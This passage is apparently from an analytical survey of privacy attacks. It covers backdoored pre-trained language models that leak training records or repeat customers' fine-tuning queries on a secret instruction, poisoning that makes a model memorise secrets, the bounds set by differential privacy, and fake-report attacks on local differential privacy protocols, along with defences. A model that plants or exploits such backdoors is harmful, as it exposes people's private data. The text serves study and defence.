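The victim would have little reason to suspect the model, because after fine-tuning the tampered GPT-Neo performed as well as the clean one and the tampered ClinicalBERT performed better. The attack's success depended on the fine-tuning method. It identified 32.6% of the ai4Privacy members with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters, but only 4.9% with a version of LoRA that stores the model in 4-bit numbers.

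Wen and colleagues recommend that companies publish checksums (hashes) of their model files, so that users can recognise an altered copy. This does not help if the original provider is the attacker.

A separate paper also called *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) shows how an attacker can recover whole training records, not just learn whether a record was in the training set. The attacker adds units to the network that act as "data traps". Each unit computes w · x + b for an input x and outputs zero unless the result is positive. The attacker sets w and b so that few records activate the unit. When a record x does, training subtracts mx from w and m from b, for some number m. If x = (0.2, 0.7) and m = 10, w changes by (−2, −7) and b changes by −10. Dividing the change in w by the change in b gives x.

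This large change also switches the unit off, so later records do not overwrite the captured one. The trap usually fails if the model classifies the captured record correctly, because the update then activates the unit more strongly. Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of images and sentences from fine-tuned models, though the added units reduced accuracy. The attacker normally needs to read the final weights, but in a small network, fewer than 10,000 queries were enough to recover an image without them.

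Later papers apply the idea to text generators. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a provider who trains a model to repeat its training queries when given a secret instruction. The behavior remains after a customer fine-tunes the model, so the provider can use the same instruction to obtain the customer's queries. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) instead describes an attack hidden in the program code that comes with the model, which looks for secrets such as passwords during training.

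### Secrets the attacker has never seen

Membership inference requires the attacker to have a specific record to test. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who knows only the form in which a secret appears, such as "SSN number for Alice is" (SSN is the US Social Security number). Such secrets occur in real training data. *Secret Stealing Attacks* cites Canadian regulators who found sensitive information in conversations used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite filtering and human review.

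The attacker writes about 100 decoy sentences, each with the same beginning as the sentence containing the private number but a different random number, and makes the model assign every decoy a low probability. Meanwhile, the victim's own training raises the probability of the true number. The model cannot do both by learning what such numbers generally look like, so it memorises the true one. Afterwards, the attacker enters the beginning of the sentence and the model completes it with the private number.

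Ordinary training on decoys would make them more likely, so the attacker needs a way to reverse its effect. Mamun and colleagues tested three levels of access:

- An attacker who controls the training procedure can tell it to increase the model's error on the decoys.
- A participant in federated learning can do the same in their own share of the training.
- An attacker who can only contribute data puts a short string of tokens before each decoy. They choose the string using a substitute model with the victim's architecture, so that ordinary training on the whole text makes the decoy less likely without the string.

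The table shows the percentage of 100 secrets to which each model assigned a probability above 50%, so two attempts would reveal such a secret at least 75% of the time. One of the ten participants in the federated system was malicious.

| Model | Parameters | No attack | Control of training | Federated participant | Data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 82 million | 0 | 99 | 85 | 54 |
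| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 0 | 100 | 93 | 57 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 1 | 100 | 100 | 76 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 0 | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 0 | 99 | 97 | 98 |

The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests. The data-only attack also worked on models that read images of medical forms, where 83% to 90% of the secrets passed the same threshold.

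These results come from conditions that favoured the attacker. The centrally trained models made 20 passes through the data, which encourages memorisation, and the data-only attacker knew their architecture. The number of decoys also needed tuning. In one data-only test, 100 decoys raised the secret's probability to 44%, but 50 raised it only to 9%, and using 500 or more was less effective than using 100. In the paper's formal definition, the decoys are numbers close to the secret, which an attacker could not choose without knowing the secret, but the worked example uses random numbers.

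Mamun and colleagues tried four defences in the federated system. M-Krum and FreqFed failed to exclude the malicious participant. Mesas excluded it, but also excluded several honest participants. AlignIns, which compares the direction of each update with that of the group, excluded only the malicious participant. The researchers did not test an attacker who adapts to AlignIns.

### The limit set by differential privacy

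In the definition of differential privacy, let A be a dataset that contains the target's record and B the same dataset without it. Let M be the process of training a model and then attacking it, and let its output be the attacker's answer, "member" or "not a member". M can include the attack because the attacker works only from the trained model and so cannot extract more about the record than the model contains.

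The probability that M answers "member" is the true-positive rate on A and the false-positive rate on B. Inserting these into the definition gives

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

If δ is negligible and the false-positive rate is 0.1%, ε = 1 limits the true-positive rate to 0.27%, and ε = 4 limits it to 5.5%. At ε = 8 the formula gives 298%, which sets no limit because a rate can't exceed 100%. Applying the definition of differential privacy to the answer "not a member" gives a second limit, but at ε = 8 that limit is 99.97%, so the guarantee still permits an almost perfect attack.

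The bound holds even if the attacker has poisoned the other records, because the definition covers every pair of datasets that differ in one record, including pairs in which the attacker wrote all the rest. A and B contain the same poison, which can change the true-positive and false-positive rates, but the inequality between them still applies. The bound also holds for a tampered pre-trained model, since training starts from the same model in both cases.

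In the CIFAR-10 attack, the true-positive rate was 590 times the false-positive rate, a ratio that differentially private training with ε below 6.4 and negligible δ would rule out. Tramèr and colleagues did not train models with differential privacy, but they tested a less demanding method that caps the error any one example can contribute. A moderate cap removed most of the advantage the attacker gained from mislabelled copies, but it did not stop ordinary membership inference or the attacker who supplied half the data.

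The limit is much looser when a person's details appear in several records, as with Alice's ten photographs and in the GPT-Neo tests.

Engineers have often accepted a large ε because known attacks did much less damage than the bound allows. Feng and Tramèr showed that this is unsafe when the pre-trained model comes from an untrusted source. They built image classifiers with a unit that responds only to the target record, so that the record influences training as strongly as the privacy method permits. An attacker who could only query the finished model then came close to the theoretical limit. They cite a production federated learning system with ε above 8 as one whose guarantee would be too loose.

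Mamun and colleagues make the stronger claim that their attack can bypass differential privacy. They found that training with differential privacy stopped GPT-2 Small from generating the secret, but they could still look for it by testing candidate numbers. For each candidate, they measured how much the model's error rose when they changed some of the digits, expecting the largest relative rise when the candidate was the true number. The table gives the results for the poisoned model. Validation loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

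| ε | Validation loss | Position of the secret among the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.81 | Top 100 |
| 100 | 4.01 | Top 100 |
| 500 | 3.76 | Top 50 |
| Infinite | 3.20 | Top 5 |
| Infinite | 1.90 | First |
| Infinite | 0.71 | First |

The secret ranked first only when ε was infinite, meaning that training had some noise but no privacy guarantee. At ε = 10, its score was below the decoys' average, so the test did not single it out. The paper does not report how many candidates were ranked, and a place in the top 100 means little if the list was short.

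Differential privacy rules out much more than this. An attacker who has learned nothing has a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing a random nine-digit number. If the number appears in only one record, an attacker with access to a model trained at ε = 10 has a chance of at most about 22,000 in a billion, or 0.002%. Contrary to what Mamun and colleagues argue, this bound also covers the shape of the model's error around the secret, because anyone who measures that shape is still working from the trained model.

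Their experiment is better evidence that adding noise for privacy makes a model perform worse. The model trained with almost no noise had a validation loss of 0.71, compared with 4.81 at ε = 10. A developer might well choose the first model and describe its training as private because it used the right algorithm.

### Membership leaks from synthetic data

When a generator is trained with differential privacy, the same guarantee covers the synthetic records it produces. In *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic*, Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi (2025) nevertheless reported measurable membership leakage from synthetic tables "even when the generator is trained with differential privacy".

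They drew many records from each generator, grouped similar ones into clusters and took the most central record of each cluster. Their success rate is the share of these central records that lie within a chosen distance of any real record. This is not a true-positive rate, because many people have ordinary records and a good generator will place synthetic records near them whether or not it trained on any particular person.

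To measure membership leakage, they would also have needed real records that the generator had never seen. But they trained every generator on the whole dataset, so there were no non-members on which to measure a false-positive rate. They also do not give ε for the two private generators, PATE-GAN and PrivBayes. Their results therefore cannot show whether either generator exceeded the bound.

The paper's summary also conflicts with its detailed results. In the summary, the attack's success rate against both private generators is below 10% on census data at a distance of 0.1. But 90% of PrivBayes's central records were within about 0.05 of a real record, so the rate for PrivBayes must have been at least 90%. Mustaquim and colleagues recommend training with differential privacy and describe the private generators as generally safer.

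The distance between synthetic and real records is a poor measure of privacy. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) points out that an exact match does not prove memorisation, since two people can have identical records, and that a lack of matches does not prove privacy. *The DCR Delusion* (2025) compared distance measures with membership inference attacks and found the measures misleading for several well-known generators.

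Ward, Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks*, tested members against non-members. Their attacker has the synthetic data and a reference set R of real records from the same population, but no access to the generator. The attacker estimates how common each kind of record is from R alone, then again after adding the target x. The score is

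score(x) = sum of [log p(s | R and x) − log p(s | R)]

over the ten synthetic records s closest to x. If adding x makes each of them 5% more likely, the score is 10 × ln 1.05, or about 0.49. It is highest when synthetic records gather around x in a region where the reference set has few people. Synthetic records close to an ordinary person therefore count for much less than they do in a simple distance measure.

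Ward and colleagues compared this attack with eight others on 1,525 synthetic datasets from nine generators. It ranked first in 38.6% of the tests by AUC-ROC, which here measures how well an attack ranks members above non-members. No other attack ranked first in more than 16.0%. Most leaks were still small. In the 100 tests where it did best at a false-positive rate of 1%, it identified an average of 5.3% of members.

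The private generator was PATE-GAN with ε = 1. The attack's average AUC-ROC against it was about 0.518, barely better than guessing. This is consistent with the privacy guarantee, which allows an AUC-ROC of up to 0.73 at ε = 1. PATE-GAN also produced the least useful data of the nine generators, and the generators with the most realistic data tended to leak the most.

A failed attack is much weaker evidence of privacy when ε is large. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) calls synthetic health data with ε = 10 robust against membership inference, after a distance-based attack did little better than chance. The test covered eight people, and at ε = 10 the guarantee does not rule out a better attack that identifies nearly all of them.

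## Fake reports under local differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what poisoned data can reveal about another person's record, but it does not keep the resulting statistics accurate. Local differential privacy makes them easier to distort. In the coin-toss survey, a person who ignores the coin and always says "yes" adds one and a half times as much to the estimate, on average, as an honest person whose true answer is yes. This happens because the estimation formula corrects for coin tosses that the dishonest person never made, and the correction grows as the privacy guarantee gets stronger.

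Large companies collect data under local differential privacy. According to Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, Google uses it to collect default homepages in Chrome, Microsoft to collect application use in Windows 10, and Apple to identify popular emojis. An attacker with enough fake accounts could make a phishing page look like a popular homepage.

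### How optimised unary encoding works

Optimised unary encoding (OUE) estimates how many people hold each item on a list, such as each possible homepage. It has four steps:

1. The user's device writes one bit for every item on the list, with a 1 for the user's own item and a 0 for all the others.
2. It randomises each bit separately. The bit for the true item stays 1 with probability p = 1/2, and every other bit becomes 1 with probability q = 1/(e^ε + 1).
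3. It sends the randomised bits to the server.
4. For each item, the server finds the share s of reports with a 1 in that position and estimates the item's frequency as (s − q) / (p − q).

If a fraction f of users hold an item, s averages q + f × (p − q), so the formula returns f on average. At ε = 1, q is about 0.269, so an item's bit is set to 1 in 26.9% of reports if nobody holds the item and in 50% if everybody does. The server scales this gap of 23.1 percentage points to the full range from 0% to 100%, which multiplies any change in s by about 4.3.

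### The leverage of a fake report

Suppose 95,000 honest users and 5,000 fake users take part at ε = 1, and the fake users always send a 1 for an item that nobody holds. The honest users send about 25,550 ones for this item by chance, and the fake users add 5,000. The share of ones is 30.55%, so the server estimates that (0.3055 − 0.2689) / 0.2311, or 15.8%, of users hold the item. Chance variation in honest reports would normally shift the estimate by about 0.6 points.

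If the fake users had claimed the item but let their devices randomise the report, the estimate would have been 5%, their true share of the users. Skipping the randomisation makes each of them count about three times. In general, if a share β of the users are fake, an item that nobody holds appears to have a frequency of

β × (1 − q) / (p − q) = β × 2e^ε / (e^ε − 1)

| ε | q | Weight of each fake user | Estimated frequency with 5% fake users, % |
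|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 21.0 | 105.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 5.1 | 25.4 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 3.2 | 15.8 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 2.0 | 10.2 |

Stronger privacy makes fake reports more effective. A smaller ε adds more noise to honest reports, so the server scales up the counts to compensate, which also magnifies the fake reports even though they contain no noise. At ε = 0.1, the promoted item appears more popular than is possible. Cao and colleagues proved that the attacker's largest possible gain rises as ε falls for OUE and two similar protocols. Weakening privacy doesn't remove the problem in OUE, because an honest user who holds the item reports a 1 only half the time. A fake user can always report a 1 and so counts at least twice as much.

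*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) proves that better design cannot eliminate this weakness in any local protocol where users report without a back-and-forth exchange with the server. Such a protocol has to make each report almost independent of the user's data, so the server's estimates must be sensitive to small changes in the reports. For frequency estimates over d items, corrupting a share of roughly ε/√d of users is enough to make the estimates useless. With 10,000 items and ε = 1, that is about 1% of users, ignoring constant factors.

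The effect of ε on attacks can differ for other statistics. *Fine-grained Poisoning Attack to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (2022) describes attacks on mean and variance estimates that work better when ε is large, whereas earlier attacks were effective when it was small.

### Promoting several items at once

An honest user has only one item, but a fake OUE report can have a 1 for every item the attacker wants to promote. Cao and colleagues call this the maximal gain attack because no other fake reports raise the targets' combined estimated frequency more. With ten unpopular targets, 5% fake users and ε = 1, that frequency rises by about 158 percentage points.

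A report with only ten 1s would look suspicious, because honest reports on a long list contain many more. The attack therefore adds 1s for other randomly chosen items until the total matches the average for honest reports.

Cao and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which phone-verified Google accounts cost 3 to 50 cents each. At those prices, the 5,000 fake accounts in the example would cost between $150 and $2,500.

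They also attacked a protocol that only identifies the most popular items. With 5% fake users, they could put ten chosen items among the top 15 on all three datasets. When the fake users claimed to have the chosen items but otherwise followed the protocol, even 10% fake users could not get one target into the top 20.

### First attempts at detection

The server can correct some of the damage without identifying the fake users. True frequencies cannot be negative and must add up to 100%, so Cao and colleagues subtracted the lowest estimated frequency from every estimate and rescaled the results. They call this normalisation.

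They also looked for groups of items that appeared together in too many reports. At ε = 1, fewer than one honest user in 200,000 would send a 1 for every item in a given group of ten, so 5,000 such reports stand out. The method fails when there are only two target items. Up to 13.4% of honest reports could contain both by chance, depending on how popular the items are, and the server doesn't know their true popularity. If both are rare, only about 11.9% of all reports, honest and fake, contain both, which is below that limit.

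The table shows the combined gain of ten targets, in percentage points, when 5% of users are fake. The data are people's cities from the US census. In k-ary randomised response (kRR), each user sends either their true item or another chosen at random. In optimised local hashing (OLH), each user picks a function that sorts the items into a few groups, then sends a randomised group number.

| Protocol | No defence | Normalisation | Removal of suspected fake users | Both |
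|---|---|---|---|---|
| kRR | 272 | 43 | – | – |
| OUE | 158 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| OLH | 118 | 43 | 118 | 43 |

Removal worked perfectly for OUE and not at all for OLH. An attacker using OLH tries to find a function that puts all ten targets in one group. Cao and colleagues tried 1,000 functions for each fake user, but the best one usually grouped only some of the targets. Which ones varied between users, so no group of ten was common enough to raise suspicion. An attacker can get the same effect in OUE by having each fake user promote a random subset of the targets, which evades detection but reduces the gain.

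### Matching the number of ones

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy*, found another pattern in the original attack, which gives every fake report the same number of ones, while the number in honest reports varies. With 1,024 items and ε = 1, honest reports contain 276 ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 14, and each fake report contains exactly 275. If all 100,000 users are honest, the server receives about 2,800 reports with 275 ones, but if 5,000 of the users are fake, it receives about 7,700.

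Their detector, Diffstats, looks for such excesses and then for items the suspicious reports share. It removes the group whose absence makes the remaining reports look most like honest ones. Its F1 score against the original attack was about 0.8 in most tests, compared with about 0.3 for the older method. A score of 0.8 could mean that the server catches 4,000 of 5,000 fake users and wrongly removes 1,000 honest ones. Diffstats also worked when each fake user promoted only some of the targets.

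Li and colleagues also designed an attack to defeat their own detector, Diffstats. The adaptive pattern attack varies the number of ones in fake reports to match the proportions expected from honest users. It calculates these proportions from a binomial distribution, which describes how many heads come up in repeated tosses of a biased coin. The generator is a simple sampler fitted to the protocol's settings, not a neural network, and needs no training data. The F1 score of Diffstats fell to zero on all three datasets when 1% to 10% of users were fake.

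The server may still be able to detect an attack even if it cannot identify the fake users. Li and colleagues discard items whose estimated counts are small enough to be noise and add up the rest. If the total exceeds the number of users, they conclude that someone has inflated the counts. This test was right in at least 98% of cases when 5% or more of the users were fake. The table shows its accuracy with 1% fake users and ε = 0.5. HST is a protocol in which each user sends one randomised value linked to a public random vector.

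| Dataset | Users | Items | OUE, % | OLH, % | HST, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 1,000,000 | 1,024 | 98 | 88 | 53 |
| Emojis | 218,477 | 1,496 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Fire department calls | 723,090 | 296 | 50 | 65 | 53 |

Half of the 40 cases in each test contained an attack, so 50% accuracy is no better than guessing. The errors were probably missed attacks, since the test correctly classified attack-free data in the experiments with more fake users. Even a perfect result on 40 cases is compatible with a true accuracy of about 91%.

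At ε = 0.5, an attacker who controls 1% of the users can still make an item that nobody holds appear to have a frequency of about 5% by having them all promote that single item.

### Range queries and rankings

Some surveys estimate how many people fall within a range, such as an age group or a part of a city. Liao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Range Query Protocols*, report that a fake user can have 5 to 10 times the influence of a normal one on such an estimate. They define influence as the change in the estimate divided by the share of fake users.

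The attack exploits Norm-Sub, a common way to clean up noisy estimates. It shifts all estimates by the same amount and sets negative ones to zero. The amount is chosen so that the results add up to 100%. Suppose a survey divides a city into 16 districts with equal populations, and the attacker wants to exaggerate the number of people in four of them. With 10% fake users and ε = 1, OUE estimates 37% for each of the four and −6% for each of the others. Norm-Sub sets the other 12 to zero and lowers the four to 25% each, so the whole population appears to live in those four districts. Their true combined share is 25%, so 10% fake users have raised the estimate by 75 points, an influence of 7.5.

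Liao and colleagues describe Norm-Sub as amplifying the attack, although in this example it lowers the four districts' total from 149% to 100%. It also reduces everyone else's estimated share to zero and turns an impossible answer into a possible one. The attack had the least effect on DHT, which doesn't use Norm-Sub, but each DHT user also sends only one bit, so the comparison doesn't isolate Norm-Sub's effect. Li and colleagues, who studied the frequencies of individual items, recommend Norm-Sub as one of the better ways to recover from a strong attack.

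Liao and colleagues also tried to detect their attack on AHEAD, a range-query protocol based on OUE, by checking the number of ones in each report. They detected the original attack about half the time. They then changed the attack to draw the number of ones from the distribution found in honest reports, and the detector raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same as with no attack. The changed attack was almost as effective as the original. They tested shares of fake users from 5% to 20% and considered 1% too few to have much effect.

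Changing a ranking can take far fewer fake users. If two apps have shares of 10.2% and 10.0%, an attacker can reverse their order at ε = 1 with about one fake user in a thousand. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (Zhan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) developed attacks that concentrate fake reports where the gaps are smallest. To push an item down, they promote its closest rivals. Recent defences that worked well against attacks on frequencies were insufficient against these.

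### Fake friendships

*Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Graphs* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on surveys of social networks. Each user sends a randomised list of friends and a randomised count of them. The server estimates how well connected each person is and how many of that person's friends know each other. Fake accounts can distort the first estimate by claiming friendships with the people they target. To distort the second, they also claim friendships with each other, which creates triangles of mutual friends.

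Each fake account claims at most the average number of friends in the noisy data, and the noise raises that average. In the smallest of the four networks He and colleagues tested, 4,039 Facebook users had an average of 44 friends. If the protocol used its whole privacy budget on the friend lists, random bits would raise the apparent average to about 115 at ε = 4 and 1,100 at ε = 1. Stronger privacy (a smaller ε) therefore lets a fake account claim many more friendships without standing out. In the experiments, a smaller ε made the attack on connectedness more effective but had little effect on the attack on mutual friends.

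He and colleagues tested two countermeasures, and neither stopped the attacks. The first looked for groups of friends that appeared together in many users' friend lists. Real friends also share friends, so a strict threshold removed genuine users and a loose one missed fake accounts. The second compared each user's reported number of friends with the length of their list. It was designed for a cruder attack, in which fake accounts report a random number of friends, but it missed many of them even there. An attacker can avoid this check by making the reported number match the list.

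### Why the server cannot check a report

A fake OUE report could also have come from an honest user. At ε = 1, more than a quarter of the honest users who don't hold an item still send a 1 for it. Local differential privacy requires this ambiguity. The server could request the user's true item and random choices, but then the user would have no privacy.

In OLH, the server can make the attack harder by picking the hash function itself. But Cao and colleagues warn that a dishonest server could pick a function that gives every item a different number, so that the reports reveal much more than they should.

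Cryptography offers a better solution. *Preventing Output-Manipulation in Local Differential Privacy using Verifiable Randomization Mechanism* (Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2021) presents verifiable versions of kRR, OUE and OLH. These imitate a trusted intermediary that randomises the user's item correctly and passes only the result to the server. The server can reject a report if the user did not follow the procedure, but it never learns the item. The extra computation was acceptable in the paper's tests.

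This would remove the extra influence fake users gain by skipping the randomisation. In the example with 5% fake users, the unpopular item would appear at 5% instead of 15.8% at ε = 1, and at 5% instead of 25.4% at ε = 0.5. The benefit is larger with ten targets because each fake user can claim only one item, so the targets' combined gain would fall from about 158 percentage points to 5.

The proof does not show that the user's item is true or that the user is a real person. Kato and colleagues leave false inputs to future work. A company could make fake accounts harder to run by requiring each device to solve a computational puzzle before it takes part, but Cao and colleagues point out that this would also burden honest users, especially those on phones.

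Cheu and colleagues also recommend secure multiparty computation, with noise added only to the final result. They suggest shuffling as well, in which an intermediary mixes the reports so that the server cannot tell who sent which. Each user then needs less noise for the same overall privacy, so the server magnifies the reports less. Cao and colleagues note that their attack also applies to shuffled reports, because users still randomise their own data.
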